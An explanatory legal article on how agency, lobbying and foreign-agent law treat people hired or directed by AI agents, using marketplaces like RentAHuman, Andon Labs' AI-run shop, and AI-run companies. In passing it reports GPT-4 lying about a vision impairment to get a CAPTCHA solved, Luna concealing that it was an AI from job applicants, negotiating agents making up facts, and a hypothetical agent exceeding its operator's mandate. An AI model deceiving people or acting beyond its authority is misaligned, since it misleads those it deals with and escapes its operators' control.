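# How agency, lobbying-disclosure and foreign-agent law apply to people who take direction from AI systems

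## What does it mean to take direction from an AI system, and does it happen?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can send messages, spend money or use other tools. It can also get things done through people, for example by advertising a paid task, choosing among the applicants, sending instructions and releasing the money afterwards. An AI-directed person is someone, paid or unpaid, who carries out instructions that an AI system chose or worded.

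Many laws govern people who act on someone else's instructions. Agency law determines when one party is responsible for what another does on its behalf. Lobbying registers show the public who pays to influence legislators; in the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 (LDA) puts paid lobbyists and their clients on a register. The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) requires people who do certain work for foreign principals to register as well. Professional conduct rules and criminal law add further duties. Most of this law developed when only people, organisations and states could give instructions, and it is not obvious how it applies when software gives them.

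### Principals, agents and persons

A legal agent is a person who has agreed to act on behalf of another party, the principal, and under that party's control. When a café owner sends an employee to order coffee beans, the owner is the principal and the employee is the legal agent. The supplier can bill the owner because the law attributes the order to the owner. Attribution means treating an act, statement or instruction as legally that of another party. Through attribution, the principal can also be blamed for what the agent does, so it matters who the principal is.

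A legal person is a human being or an entity, such as a company, that can hold rights, owe duties and be sued. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot own the money it spends or be sued. The word "agent" is ambiguous here because computer scientists use it for software and lawyers use it for people.

When a person takes direction from an AI system, the software gives the instruction and the human carries it out. The more familiar legal question is about the reverse, software acting for a human or company, as when a court has to decide whether an airline must pay a refund its chatbot promised. An AI-directed person is clearly a legal person whom others can sue or prosecute, but it is unclear whom, if anyone, the law would treat as giving the instruction. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who signed up as a worker on one such marketplace,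 lists three parties who might be on the other side of the worker's contract: the developer who built the AI agent, the company that owns the account, or the marketplace itself.

Taking advice is not quite the same as taking direction. Someone who asks a chatbot how best to argue for a bill they already support is taking advice, because they are still pursuing their own goal. The distinction is blurry, and agency law's test of control is probably the most useful guide to it.

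### One errand, four cases

Suppose an AI agent writes a listing on an online marketplace that offers $200 for an afternoon's work in Washington. The worker must meet a legislator's staff, argue for a particular bill using talking points the agent wrote, and send back notes on the meeting and a photograph taken outside the office. The agent picks a woman from the applicants. She accepts and goes to the meeting, the agent approves her notes and photograph, and she collects her fee.

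How the law treats her may depend on facts she never sees, above all those about the AI agent's operator. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and gives it its goal, and is often not the developer of the underlying model. Four versions of the story illustrate how these facts can matter.

1. The AI agent passes on the wishes of a known operator. A trade association runs it, has told it to win support for the bill, and posts the listing under its own name.
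2. The AI agent has a hidden operator. The association wants exactly the same thing, but the account carries an invented name and the listing mentions no client.
3. The AI agent departs from its operator's wishes. The association asked only for a weekly summary of the bill's progress, and the AI agent hired the woman anyway. Nobody at the association knows.
4. The AI agent runs a company. The account belongs to an AI-run company, a legal entity whose decisions an AI system makes, whether or not humans own it. No human being ever formed a view on the bill.

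The case with a known operator raises little that is new, because the association is the obvious principal, just as it would be if a junior employee had taken the AI agent's place. When the operator is hidden, a principal may well exist but is hard to find. The case where the AI agent departs from its operator's wishes is more awkward, because the only candidate for principal did not want the meeting to happen. As the JURIST commentary points out, a generative system can turn a broad goal into a specific order that its operator did not draft or check and could not have foreseen. The AI-run company is a legal person that can be sued, but there may be no human whose intentions count as the company's.

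From the woman's side all four look alike. She has the same listing, the same talking points and the same $200.

In an unpaid variant, a man talks with an AI system every evening and comes to share what he takes to be its opinion of the bill. When it suggests a visit to the legislator's office, he goes. He has no fee, contract or listing to show anyone. Because the LDA concerns paid lobbyists, his case tests the rules that do not depend on payment.

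### From a laboratory test to a marketplace

The best-known early case of software recruiting a human was a safety test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, examined what the model could do with money and internet access. With researchers prompting it and handling some steps, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep bots out. The worker asked whether the customer was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

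Three years later two software engineers, Alex Liteplo and Patricia Tani, built RentAHuman, a marketplace for such errands, which opened on 1 February 2026. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) describes how a job runs. A developer connects an AI agent to the site through either the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to call outside tools, or an ordinary programming interface (API). The agent can then search a directory of people by location and hourly rate. It either messages one of them directly or posts a "bounty", a public advertisement with instructions and a price, and people apply. The site holds the money in escrow while the chosen worker does the job. The worker then uploads proof, typically a photograph with a time stamp or location data. Once the agent has checked the proof, the site releases payment in cryptocurrency,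 through the payment company Stripe, or as platform credit.

After the first step, no human needs to act on the hiring side, but a human can also do every step by hand. RentAHuman invites customers to pick someone nearby themselves "or let your AI agent make the match". The site's existence therefore doesn't show how often AI agents hire people.

### Who posts the listings?

The larger of two published audits suggests that AI systems request few of the tasks listed on RentAHuman and a much smaller rival. For *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) collected every listing that searches of the two platforms returned on 31 May 2026, then removed promotions and other entries that contained no task. Of the 779 remaining tasks, 676 had a requester labelled "human", 72 had a label linking the requester to an agent or bot, and 31 had the label "other". The 72 came from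 only 20 display names. Users or the platforms supply these labels, and nobody can verify them from the public data.

There is good reason to distrust the labels on RentAHuman listings. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) examined 303 listings on 20 February and checked how each was posted, which the site's server records in the requester's identifier. The web page accounted for 204, the API for 52 and MCP for 47. About a third therefore came through channels meant for software, yet all 99 of these were labelled "human". The channel doesn't settle who made the decision either, because a person can write a script that posts through an API and a bot can operate a web browser. Mehta and Deshkumar found some listings that looked like an AI agent's own work, including sub-tasks from an account named "Cursor Agent", after a coding assistant, but they could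 not rule out a human behind them.

Liteplo's account is consistent with the labels. "Most listings are posted by humans who run or use agents," he told the newspaper El País, as Pérez Colomé (2026) reported in October in *Hire a human*. But a human who "uses" an AI agent may post a listing that the agent proposed, worded and priced. The worker who accepts it would then be an AI-directed person, even though a human posted it. None of the three counts (labels, channels or the founder's impression) measures how often this happens.

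Information passes mostly from the worker to the employer. Of the 779 tasks in YeckehZaare's audit, 241 included a request for some proof of identity and 378 required action in the physical world. Mehta and Deshkumar observe that workers cannot reliably tell whether a human, an AI agent or an automated script is employing them, and that they see the task but not its purpose.

### Profiles are not jobs

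By early December 2026, RentAHuman was advertising more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile shows only that somebody offered to work. In March, when the site had about 590,000 profiles, Tani put the number of completed jobs at more than 5,500, according to Becher, or roughly one job for every hundred profiles. No outsider has checked the job count, and it does not separate jobs commissioned by AI agents from those commissioned by humans.

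The listings are also unreliable evidence of completed work. In February the home page advertised 12,049 bounties. Mehta and Deshkumar found that their 303 listings offered exactly 12,049 places for workers, so the advertised figure was probably the number of places. Of the 37 listings marked "completed", 35 showed no place filled. One of the two researchers applied for a task, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent in a screenshot, but never received an acceptance or any money. By the time of YeckehZaare's audit, requesters had cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. Becher notes that a Wired reporter who offered to work for $5 an hour had no success, and got the impression that human founders were steering many of the supposedly autonomous bots to promote their own start-ups.

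Some jobs certainly happen. Pérez Colomé describes a person in Budapest who earned $70 for spending two hours holding up a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the idea and the money came from an artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site. In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles in front of the City Hall for ten minutes and filming it, for a requester who gave no reason. The Porto job is a more useful precedent for the Washington errand because it shows that a person will turn up at a public building and follow odd instructions from a stranger for very little money, though it does not show that an AI agent was behind the request.

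Neither audit reports a listing for someone to lobby a legislator. The closest examples in Mehta and Deshkumar's data are five listings to buy social-media activity from real people, at a median of $1 each and with up to 500 places in a single listing. Data like these would not include people who follow an AI system's directions without pay, because there would be no listing or payment to record.

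### AI agents that manage staff

The evidence is firmer for ordinary employment, largely because one company has run its experiments in public. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, began with a vending machine in the San Francisco office of Anthropic, an AI developer. In 2026 it moved on to a shop in the same city, Andon Market, and a café in Stockholm. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company signed a three-year lease on the shop, gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on one of Anthropic's Claude models, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, and hired the staff.

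For the café, the lead AI agent advertised for a barista, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by telephone and made offers, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Luna, the AI that runs a shop in San Francisco, had hired three people by August, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*. In April, Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) described human attendants greeting customers and restocking shelves while Luna dealt with suppliers and prices. These people plainly take direction from an AI system.

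Some job applicants may not have known that Luna was an AI system when they applied. According to a summary of Andon Labs' launch post, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna did not tell candidates that it was an AI system when it judged that telling them would hurt its chances of hiring them.

Legally, though, the shop's workers are employed by Andon Labs, not by Luna, and their pay is guaranteed. Andon Labs says it does this so that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone". The shop is an instance of the known operator, because the workers can name the company behind the AI agent and take it to court. It is not an AI-run company in the sense of the fourth case, although Lichtenberg reports that Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes the businesses as having no human decision-makers.

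The shop's most publicised episode, reported in August 2026 headlines as the first time an AI had fired a human, doesn't fit that description well. The worker had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy under which three unexcused late arrivals in 30 days led to a formal warning, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), but had failed to apply it for weeks. Andon Labs' staff stepped in, told Luna to search its records for the policy, and asked whether the employee was a good fit. Luna first recommended a formal warning, and recommended dismissal only after a staff member had mentioned earlier warnings and prompted it again, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. Humans at Andon Labs then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. An employment tribunal would probably find that they, rather than Luna, dismissed the worker.

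## Can an AI system be a principal in agency law?

An AI system almost certainly cannot be a principal under current American law. A person who follows an AI system's instructions may still have a principal, because the law can treat those instructions as coming from whoever runs the system. Most agency law comes from court decisions rather than statutes. The usual starting point is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of those decisions by a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. The Restatement does not bind courts, but they often follow it.

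Recent scholarship on AI and agency law is mostly about software that acts for people. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) asks whether an AI agent may delegate its user's tasks to humans or to other AI systems, but the AI agent is still acting on its user's orders. How agency law applies to a human who takes direction from software must therefore largely be inferred.

### The definition, piece by piece

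Under § 1.01 of the Restatement, agency arises when one person, the principal, shows another, the agent, that the agent is to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent agrees. The relationship is fiduciary, so the agent must put the principal's interests first. The woman who accepts $200 to argue for a bill in Washington seems at first to meet most of these requirements.

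The principal must show assent outwardly, and private thoughts matter little. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) illustrates the same approach in contract law with *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which the court enforced a man's sale of his farm although he said he had signed as a joke. Any reasonable reader would take a listing that offers money for a described errand as assent. Software can produce these outward signs without having a mind, but they must still be attributable to someone.

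The agent must also act on the principal's behalf, which means more than providing a service. The person who walked in circles outside Porto's City Hall for €9 did what a customer wanted, but hardly represented anyone. The woman in Washington comes closer to being an agent because she argues someone else's case to a third party.

An AI agent most resembles a principal in its control over the person it hires. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) quotes the Restatement's commentary that a principal keeps the capacity to assess the agent's performance, give instructions and end the relationship. An AI agent that hires a worker on a marketplace can do all three. For example, it can check a photograph of the work, send new instructions if a meeting moves, and cancel the job if the worker doesn't turn up.

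The control test also helps to separate direction from advice. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening but has never agreed to follow its instructions is probably nobody's agent, because he can ignore its suggestions without breaking a commitment to anyone. That he is unpaid doesn't settle the matter, since a volunteer can also be an agent. If he had promised a campaign group that he would follow its chatbot's instructions, he might well be the group's agent.

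Finally, the agent must consent. The woman does so by accepting the job, and the Restatement's rule on subagents suggests that she can consent to act for someone she cannot identify. Under § 3.15, when an agent with authority to do so appoints a helper, the helper becomes an agent of both the appointing agent and the original principal. The rule does not require the helper and the original principal to have met.

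### Why a computer program does not qualify

The difficulty is that the definition requires both the principal and the agent to be a "person", which section 1.04 limits to legal persons, including government bodies. *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, a 2020 student note by Powell, explains how comment e to that section applies this limit to software. A computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent, and the comment classes programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Animals and inanimate objects fall into the same category. The accompanying notes cite a case against a robber about whether a dog could be a dangerous weapon under an armed-robbery statute.

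Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency and business entities, adds that a program cannot be an agent even when it serves as an intermediary. An AI system that stands between a trade association and a worker is such an intermediary.

Section 3.04 leads to the same result for a different reason. Whether anything other than a human being can be a principal depends on the law that governs it. A Delaware corporation can be a principal because Delaware corporate law gives it that capacity. No comparable law exists for AI systems.

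Powell thinks the exclusion is out of date. The comment describes programs "at present", meaning 2006, and the article it relies on discussed machines that merely respond to their internal programming. Powell argues that systems that can handle situations nobody planned for deserve recognition as persons in agency law. But that article gave several reasons for the exclusion: a machine owes no duties, has no volition, cannot be sued and has no interests of its own. Better AI weakens the point about volition and perhaps, more controversially, the one about interests, but not the other two. A system that can plan and pay for a lobbying visit still cannot appear as a defendant or satisfy a judgment, so a court would probably leave the change to a legislature.

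If a human assistant had hired the woman for the association, she would be a subagent, and the assistant would be responsible to the association for her conduct. An AI agent cannot fill that legal role, so the woman is either the operator's own agent or has no principal.

### When the operator is known

Legislatures dealt with part of this problem when shopping moved online, by adopting the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute now in force in 49 states and the District of Columbia. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that can start or answer a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Under § 14, an individual can form a contract with such a program by doing something she is free to refuse and knows will complete the deal. Clicking "accept" on a marketplace job fits that description well. Section 9 attributes an electronic message to a person if it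 was that person's act, and under the official commentary, the acts of a person's electronic agent are the person's own.

Despite its name, an electronic agent is a tool and not a legal agent. Gervais and Nay explain that the operator's decision to deploy the system for transactions supplies the intention that a contract needs. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, however, protects a contract that an electronic agent helped to make only if the program's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Some other rule must first establish that attribution.

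These rules give a fairly clear answer in the first test case. The association told its AI agent to win support for the bill and posted the listing under its own name, so the listing is the association's offer and the later messages are its instructions. The association could not avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024, Air Canada suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. As Desai and Riedl recount, the tribunal rejected the argument. That decision does not bind American courts, but they seem unlikely to be more sympathetic.

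Suppose the instructions also tell the woman to hire a room near the legislator's office for a briefing, for $400. If she signs for the association with authority to do so, the contract is between the association and the venue, and she is not a party to it. The Fifth Circuit (2011), a federal appeals court, applied this rule to two people who had acted for a company called Beacon. It held that an arbitration clause in Beacon's contract did not bind them personally, even though one of them had signed the contract. If the woman pays for the room herself, the association must reimburse her because the expense was authorised.

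She must act loyally for the association's benefit under § 8.01 and follow its lawful instructions under § 8.09. She owes no duties to the AI agent itself. If the agent sent her a message that she knew the association would reject, her loyalty to the association would come first, and the safe course would be to ask a human at the association before acting.

### When the operator is hidden

In the second test case, the association is the principal even though it used an invented account name to hide its identity. It assented to the errand, kept control of it through its software, and stood to benefit. The invented name does, however, affect the worker's legal exposure.

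Suppose she tells the venue that she is booking for a client but cannot say which one. The client is then an unidentified principal, and § 6.02 of the Restatement makes her a party to the contract along with the client. If she instead books in her own name and mentions nobody, the association is an undisclosed principal, and § 6.03 also makes her a party. Either way, the venue can demand the $400 from her. Desai and Riedl explain that a venue that doesn't know who the principal is cannot judge whether that principal will pay, so it relies at least partly on the person making the booking.

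The venue can also sue the association if it learns the association's identity. Under § 2.06, an undisclosed principal cannot rely on private limits on its agent's authority that an outsider would not have expected. An instruction to spend no more than $300 would probably not protect the association against the venue's claim. English law also lets outsiders sue an undisclosed principal. In *MSH Ltd v HCS Ltd*, a 2025 decision of the High Court in London, the judge began from Lord Denning's statement that an undisclosed principal can sue and be sued on a contract, unless the terms confine it to the named parties.

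These rules developed for agents who know whom they work for. A buyer who acquires land for a secretive developer takes on personal liability, but can then claim reimbursement from the developer. The woman in Washington has the same right, though neither she nor the venue knows who her principal is. She may have to get the name from the marketplace before she can claim reimbursement.

None of this obliges her to tell outsiders whom she acts for, because ordinary agency law contains no general duty to do so. An agent who stays silent is, however, personally liable on the contract, and Desai and Riedl see that liability as an incentive to disclose, since the agent is best placed to supply the information. But the incentive operates only where there is a contract. A conversation with a legislator's staff creates none, so the woman can argue for the bill and leave without mentioning a client,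 and she will have broken no rule of agency law. Lying is riskier, because an outsider whom she falsely told that she was acting for nobody might be able to cancel a contract or sue for fraud, although these remedies also mostly require a deal or a financial loss. Any duty to volunteer the information to a legislator's office must come from somewhere else, such as a lobbying statute.

Computer scientists, too, have paid little attention to outsiders. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that the field's standard model of an agent covers the program and its user but leaves out the people the program deals with. They propose that developers of AI agents for online commerce treat disclosing the principal as part of training a system to be honest. This might help the worker learn who has hired her, if the hidden operator uses a model trained this way and doesn't instruct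 it otherwise.

### When there is nobody behind the instructions

There may also be no person with legal capacity behind the listing. For example, an AI agent may have acted so far outside its operator's wishes that a court will not treat the operator as having sent the messages. In that case, the woman signs for the room "on behalf of" an account name that belongs to no one.

Under section 6.04 of the Restatement, someone who makes a contract on behalf of a principal that does not exist or lacks capacity becomes a party to it if she knew or had reason to know of the problem, unless the other party agreed otherwise. New York courts apply a similar rule. The Commercial Division Blog, which covers that state's business courts, reports a ruling in which the court refused to dismiss a claim against a defendant personally over a contract he had signed for another entity. The court explained that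 someone who acts for a principal "with no legal status" is personally liable, and that a defendant who claims to have been only an agent must prove both that he disclosed the agency and that the company existed to avoid liability.

An AI system is hard to place in the older cases because it exists but is not a legal person. In *Equipto Division Aurora Equipment Co. v. Yarmouth*, a 1996 appeal in Washington State, the court described two common-law rules. A person who contracts in the name of a non-existent principal is generally liable on the contract, on the theory that the parties must have meant to bind someone who exists. If the principal exists but lacks capacity, the signatory is liable only if further conditions are met. A worker who signed for an AI system might argue for the second, more lenient rule. Section 6.04 would make that argument difficult because it treats both situations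 alike, and the New York phrase "no legal status" describes an AI system fairly well.

Her better defence may be that she sensibly assumed there was an ordinary customer and had no reason to know otherwise, given how little the marketplace tells her about who has hired her. She might then not become a party to the contract under § 6.04, but she could still be liable under § 6.10. That section treats a person who claims to contract for another without the power to bind them as implicitly promising that she has authority, and requires her to compensate an outsider who loses money when the promise proves false. She would avoid this liability if she had warned the venue that she could not vouch for her client. Otherwise the venue can probably recover its $400 from her under one section or the other.

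With no principal, the woman would owe nobody a duty of loyalty or obedience. She could drop the errand halfway, or tell the bill's opponents everything she had heard at the meeting, without breaching a fiduciary duty. Other obligations, such as a confidentiality clause in the marketplace's terms, might still restrict her.

### The worker's own wrongs

Tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as defamation and negligence, is simpler and worse for the worker. An agent is liable for her own torts even when she does exactly what her principal authorised. If the talking points contain a false accusation against one of the bill's opponents and she repeats it carelessly, that opponent may be able to sue her for defamation. It doesn't help her that an AI system wrote the accusation or worded it confidently.

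The AI system's operator may also be liable. Under section 7.07 of the Restatement, an employer is liable for torts that an employee commits within the scope of employment. An agent counts as an employee if the principal can control how the work is done as well as what is done. People who do one-off errands are usually independent contractors, but an AI system can supervise them far more closely than a busy human client would. If it scripts each sentence the worker says, chooses which entrance to use and requires a photograph at every stage, a court might attribute that control to the operator and decide that the worker was an employee. This could happen even if no one at the operator wanted or noticed such close supervision.

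An operator can also be liable for its own carelessness in choosing or supervising an agent. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, gives the example of someone who hires a pizza courier knowing that he always drives blindfolded. By analogy, an operator that let software recruit strangers for delicate work without any checks might be negligent even if it had never heard of the particular worker. Criminal liability follows different rules. For example, a person who uses an unwitting human to commit a crime is guilty of that crime.

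### Does an autonomous AI agent leave a gap?

The third test case is the hard one, because the association wanted only a weekly summary and did not know about the errand.

The first thing to look for is actual authority, which is probably missing. Under § 2.01, it depends on what an agent reasonably believes the principal wishes, given what the principal has communicated. Software is not an agent, so a court would have to apply the test by analogy and ask what the instruction could reasonably cover. A request for a summary might cover buying a subscription to a legislative news service, but it is hard to read as permission to hire a lobbyist.

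The worker, now the third party, may have a better claim based on what the association allowed her to believe. Apparent authority under § 2.03 requires her to have reasonably believed, because of something the association itself said or did, that the AI agent had authority to act for it. She would have a decent argument if the association had opened a marketplace account in its own name, funded it and given the AI agent the password. Section 2.05 goes a little further and makes a person liable for carelessly causing another to believe that a transaction was on that person's behalf, if the one who believed it justifiably relied on it to her detriment. Neither rule helps the worker if the AI agent opened the account by itself under a made-up name. The association could also ratify the errand afterwards, for instance by using her notes, but only if it knew the facts.

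Gervais and Nay are more confident that existing law is adequate. Their white paper, which Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics published in May 2026, separates the status of an AI system (whether it is a legal person) from attribution (whether someone else is responsible for what it does). Courts already attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds, and hold employers responsible for things their employees did without being asked. On this view, someone who gives an AI agent a broad mandate, such as "negotiate the best available terms", takes the risk of how it uses its discretion. Greater autonomy therefore usually strengthens the case against the operator.

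They support the argument with two experiments. In one, a pair of AI agents negotiated software licences in 100 simulated sessions, with goals but no templates or tactics. The agents produced terms that nobody had suggested and regularly made things up, including budget ceilings. In the other, an AI agent had to build a piece of server software while the researchers' set-up caused failures in its environment. It often changed its method, but in 50 trials it never replaced the goal with a different one. The results suggest that AI agents often choose unexpected means but less often replace the goal itself. That would make the third test case less typical than an AI agent that lobbies too aggressively for a client who did want lobbying. The evidence is weak, however, because a coding task gives an agent little reason to take up politics, and because an AI coding tool designed and ran both experiments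 with little human steering.

A more serious problem with applying the phantom-agent argument here is that Gervais and Nay's own test in contract requires the operator to have outwardly shown an intention to authorise "the type of transaction at issue". An association that asked for a weekly summary showed no such intention. Their argument about broad mandates works well for an instruction like "help us with this bill" but badly for a narrow one.

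A different justification would extend liability further. Dalley, in *A Theory of Agency Law*, argues that the law's purpose is to make those who choose to act through agents bear the foreseeable consequences along with the benefits. If AI agents are known to overreach, some overreaching is a foreseeable consequence of using one. California has moved partly in this direction. A 2025 statute stops defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, according to *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, a commentary by Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) from the law firm Jones Walker. The statute doesn't create strict liability, so the association could still argue that it caused no harm or that it couldn't have foreseen the harm.

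So there may be no gap in financial liability. The woman has a reasonable chance of recovering her $200 from the association, as does anyone she has defamed of recovering damages. But being liable does not make the association the person she lobbied for, because estoppel under § 2.05 makes it pay even though it never assented to the errand. If the legislator's staff later ask whose views they heard, "the association's" would be false, and agency law provides no other answer.

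David Vladeck foresaw a version of this in "Machines Without Principals", a 2014 law review article about driverless cars. He thought existing liability rules work well enough while a machine's conduct can be traced to human instructions or a human mistake. He thought they become strained once machines act on decisions that no human directed and nobody can explain afterwards, because it is then artificial to call the machine anyone's agent. His main answer was strict liability, so that injured people would not have to prove fault. His analysis seems too pessimistic in one way for the third test case, where the association is easy to identify as the party that switched the system on. Strict liability also addresses a different problem, because it compensates people for injuries such as those from a car crash, and a polite meeting about a bill may injure nobody.

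In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Christina Lee (2025), a law professor unconnected with the Jones Walker commentary, raises nearly the opposite worry, that there are too many candidates for principal rather than too few. She argues that the companies that build AI agents have a persistent and largely hidden influence over what those agents do, even while the agents are supposedly acting for their users. She would adapt agency law's existing tools to deal with such companies rather than abandon those tools. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, had earlier used the phrase "shadow principals" for platforms and advertisers as well as developers. Agency law allows an agent to have several principals, but only if they appoint the agent. A developer that trained a model two years ago did not appoint the woman in Washington,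 has never heard of her and has no practical way to stop her, so it is not her principal under the definition in § 1.01.

How much this matters in the third test case depends on why the AI agent departed from its instructions. It may have misread the request, or its training may have made it too inclined to help, in which case the developer shaped its behaviour without caring about the bill. Riedl and Desai give a more troubling commercial example, in which a shopping agent picks a $450 offer over a $425 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A developer with a stake in legislation could, in principle, bias its AI agents in the same way. The errand would then resemble the second test case, with the developer as the hidden party and the association concealing its role. Proving this would require evidence of how the developer trained the model, which neither the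 woman nor the association would normally have.

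## What changes if the AI system runs a company?

A company can be a principal even if software makes all of its decisions, although the software itself cannot. Company statutes let a company act as a principal, own money, make contracts and hire people. In the fourth test case, an AI-run company owns the marketplace account, so the woman who argues for the bill in Washington has a principal in the ordinary legal sense. An AI-run company can also be a lobbyist's client and, if it was formed abroad, a foreign principal.

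The AI system is still a tool, and the company is in effect its operator, so the listing counts as the company's own. This probably makes the AI-run company an easier case than the association whose AI agent hires a lobbyist unasked, where a court has to compare what the software did with what its operator wanted. If a company's rules provide that it will act as the AI system decides, there is no separate human wish for the software to depart from, and its decision to support the bill is the company's. No court seems to have ruled on this.

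Having a principal may not help the woman much in practice. She can sue the company for her $200, but owners do not normally pay a company's debts, and a company set up with $500 may have nothing left by then. Courts sometimes make owners pay if the owners have abused the company form, for instance by mixing its money with their own, but someone first has to find an owner. She also owes the company loyalty but has no human to ask what its interests are. She could telephone the trade association if a message looked wrong, whereas software might answer a call to this company.

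### A company with nobody in it

The idea dates from 1986, when the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen described a "personless corporation" in *Rights, Persons, and Organizations*. As the JURIST commentary retells it, an ordinary company gradually replaces its workers with machines and hands its decisions to computers. It then buys back its own shares until it has no owners. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law prevented this, and that outsiders would hardly notice the change.

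Corporate statutes allow less than the story suggests. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person and gives no votes to shares that a corporation holds in itself. A Delaware corporation that had bought back all its shares would therefore have nobody to elect its directors. Computers could still make the decisions in practice if the directors approved whatever the computers proposed, though those directors might breach their duties.

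In articles published in 2014 and 2015, Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, described how to put software in control of a more flexible kind of business, the limited liability company (LLC). An LLC protects its owners, called members, from its debts and lets them write most of its internal rules in an operating agreement.

1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the LLC acts as an autonomous system determines.
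3. The agreement provides that the LLC will continue even if it has no members.
4. She withdraws, leaving an LLC that no human owns or manages.

Under this scheme, the software controls what a legal person does without becoming one. For most commercial purposes, that control is nearly as useful as legal personhood.

The founder's withdrawal is the weak point, because under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern answers that most rules in such statutes are defaults, which apply only if the operating agreement doesn't replace them. The 90-day rule is not on the uniform act's list of rules that an agreement cannot change, so the act, read literally, allows a founder to override it in the operating agreement.

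Critics such as Matthew Scherer, in "Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues" (2018), doubt that courts would accept this. Their doubts seem reasonable, because an operating agreement is by definition an agreement of the members, and it is odd for one to govern a company that has none. The 90 days presumably exist to let heirs or investors find a replacement after the last member dies or leaves, and a judge could easily conclude that the legislature never meant to let a company go without members permanently. State laws also differ. Delaware's statute dissolves a memberless LLC unless someone steps in within 90 days or another period set in the agreement. A drafter might set a period of several centuries, but a court might not honor it.

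The founder can avoid this dispute by remaining the only member, collecting any profits and never overruling the software. The company then has an owner, so the objections to a memberless LLC don't arise. Two LLCs might also own each other, so that each has a member but no human owns either. The woman in Washington is most likely to meet an AI-run company with a passive human owner, since it needs no unusual legal structure.

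Lynn LoPucki accepted Bayern's conclusion and was alarmed by it. In "Algorithmic Entities" (2018), LoPucki argued that entities without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where software has the greatest advantage over people, and that a company's legal identity would help the software conceal what it was. LoPucki thought governments would struggle to prevent this. Software can lawfully control most types of company in most countries, and a company can quickly move to another legal regime. Governments, especially in the United States, cannot tell who controls the companies they register. States also compete for registrations, so a strict state would lose business. The prediction about crime is speculative, but the point about registration can be checked by reading the forms that founders file.

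### State laws against AI personhood

Several US states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person, which might seem to rule all this out. A 2022 Idaho statute denies personhood to AI, along with animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its general definition of "person" in 2023. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI, plants, bodies of water and the weather, among other things.

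These laws stop a court from treating the AI system itself as a person, which courts were already unlikely to do, but they still allow a person to form an ordinary LLC and run it by following an AI system's decisions. The LLC is the legal person, and it gets that status from the company statute rather than from the software. North Dakota's wording is the clearest example, because its definition of a person excludes AI but still includes organisations.

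An opponent of AI-run companies could argue that a memberless LLC amounts to AI personhood, and that Utah's ban on "recognising" such personhood should cover it. The argument is weaker if the LLC still has a human member. It would also have to overcome the general American rule that the law of the state where a company was formed governs its internal affairs. Under that rule, Utah's courts would normally apply Delaware law to decide who may manage a Delaware LLC.

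A law aimed at the problem would have to regulate who may run a company. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would bar AI systems from serving as a company's director, officer or manager, in addition to denying them personhood. Even under the bill, a human manager could approve whatever an AI system recommends. By contrast, Wyoming's law on blockchain-based companies, as first enacted in 2021, allowed an LLC to declare itself "algorithmically managed".

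### Argentina's automated companies

Argentina's government wants to explicitly permit companies run by AI systems with no people behind them, which an American founder would have to arrange through an operating agreement. Existing Argentine law requires a company's members to be humans or legal persons represented by humans, according to the business newspaper El Cronista. On 29 May 2026 the government sent Congress a bill to replace the company law in force since 1972.

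President Javier Milei of Argentina argued for a "non-human corporation" in the Financial Times on 4 June, with a contribution from Federico Sturzenegger, the minister for deregulation. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, AI agents or robots would operate the company, which could have human shareholders but would not need them. Milei called limited liability a precondition for AI systems that exercise independent judgement in unpredictable environments, and compared the proposal to the founding of the Dutch East India Company in 1602. The comparison fits automated companies with shareholders better than those without, because limited liability encourages people to invest by ensuring they can lose only what they put in.

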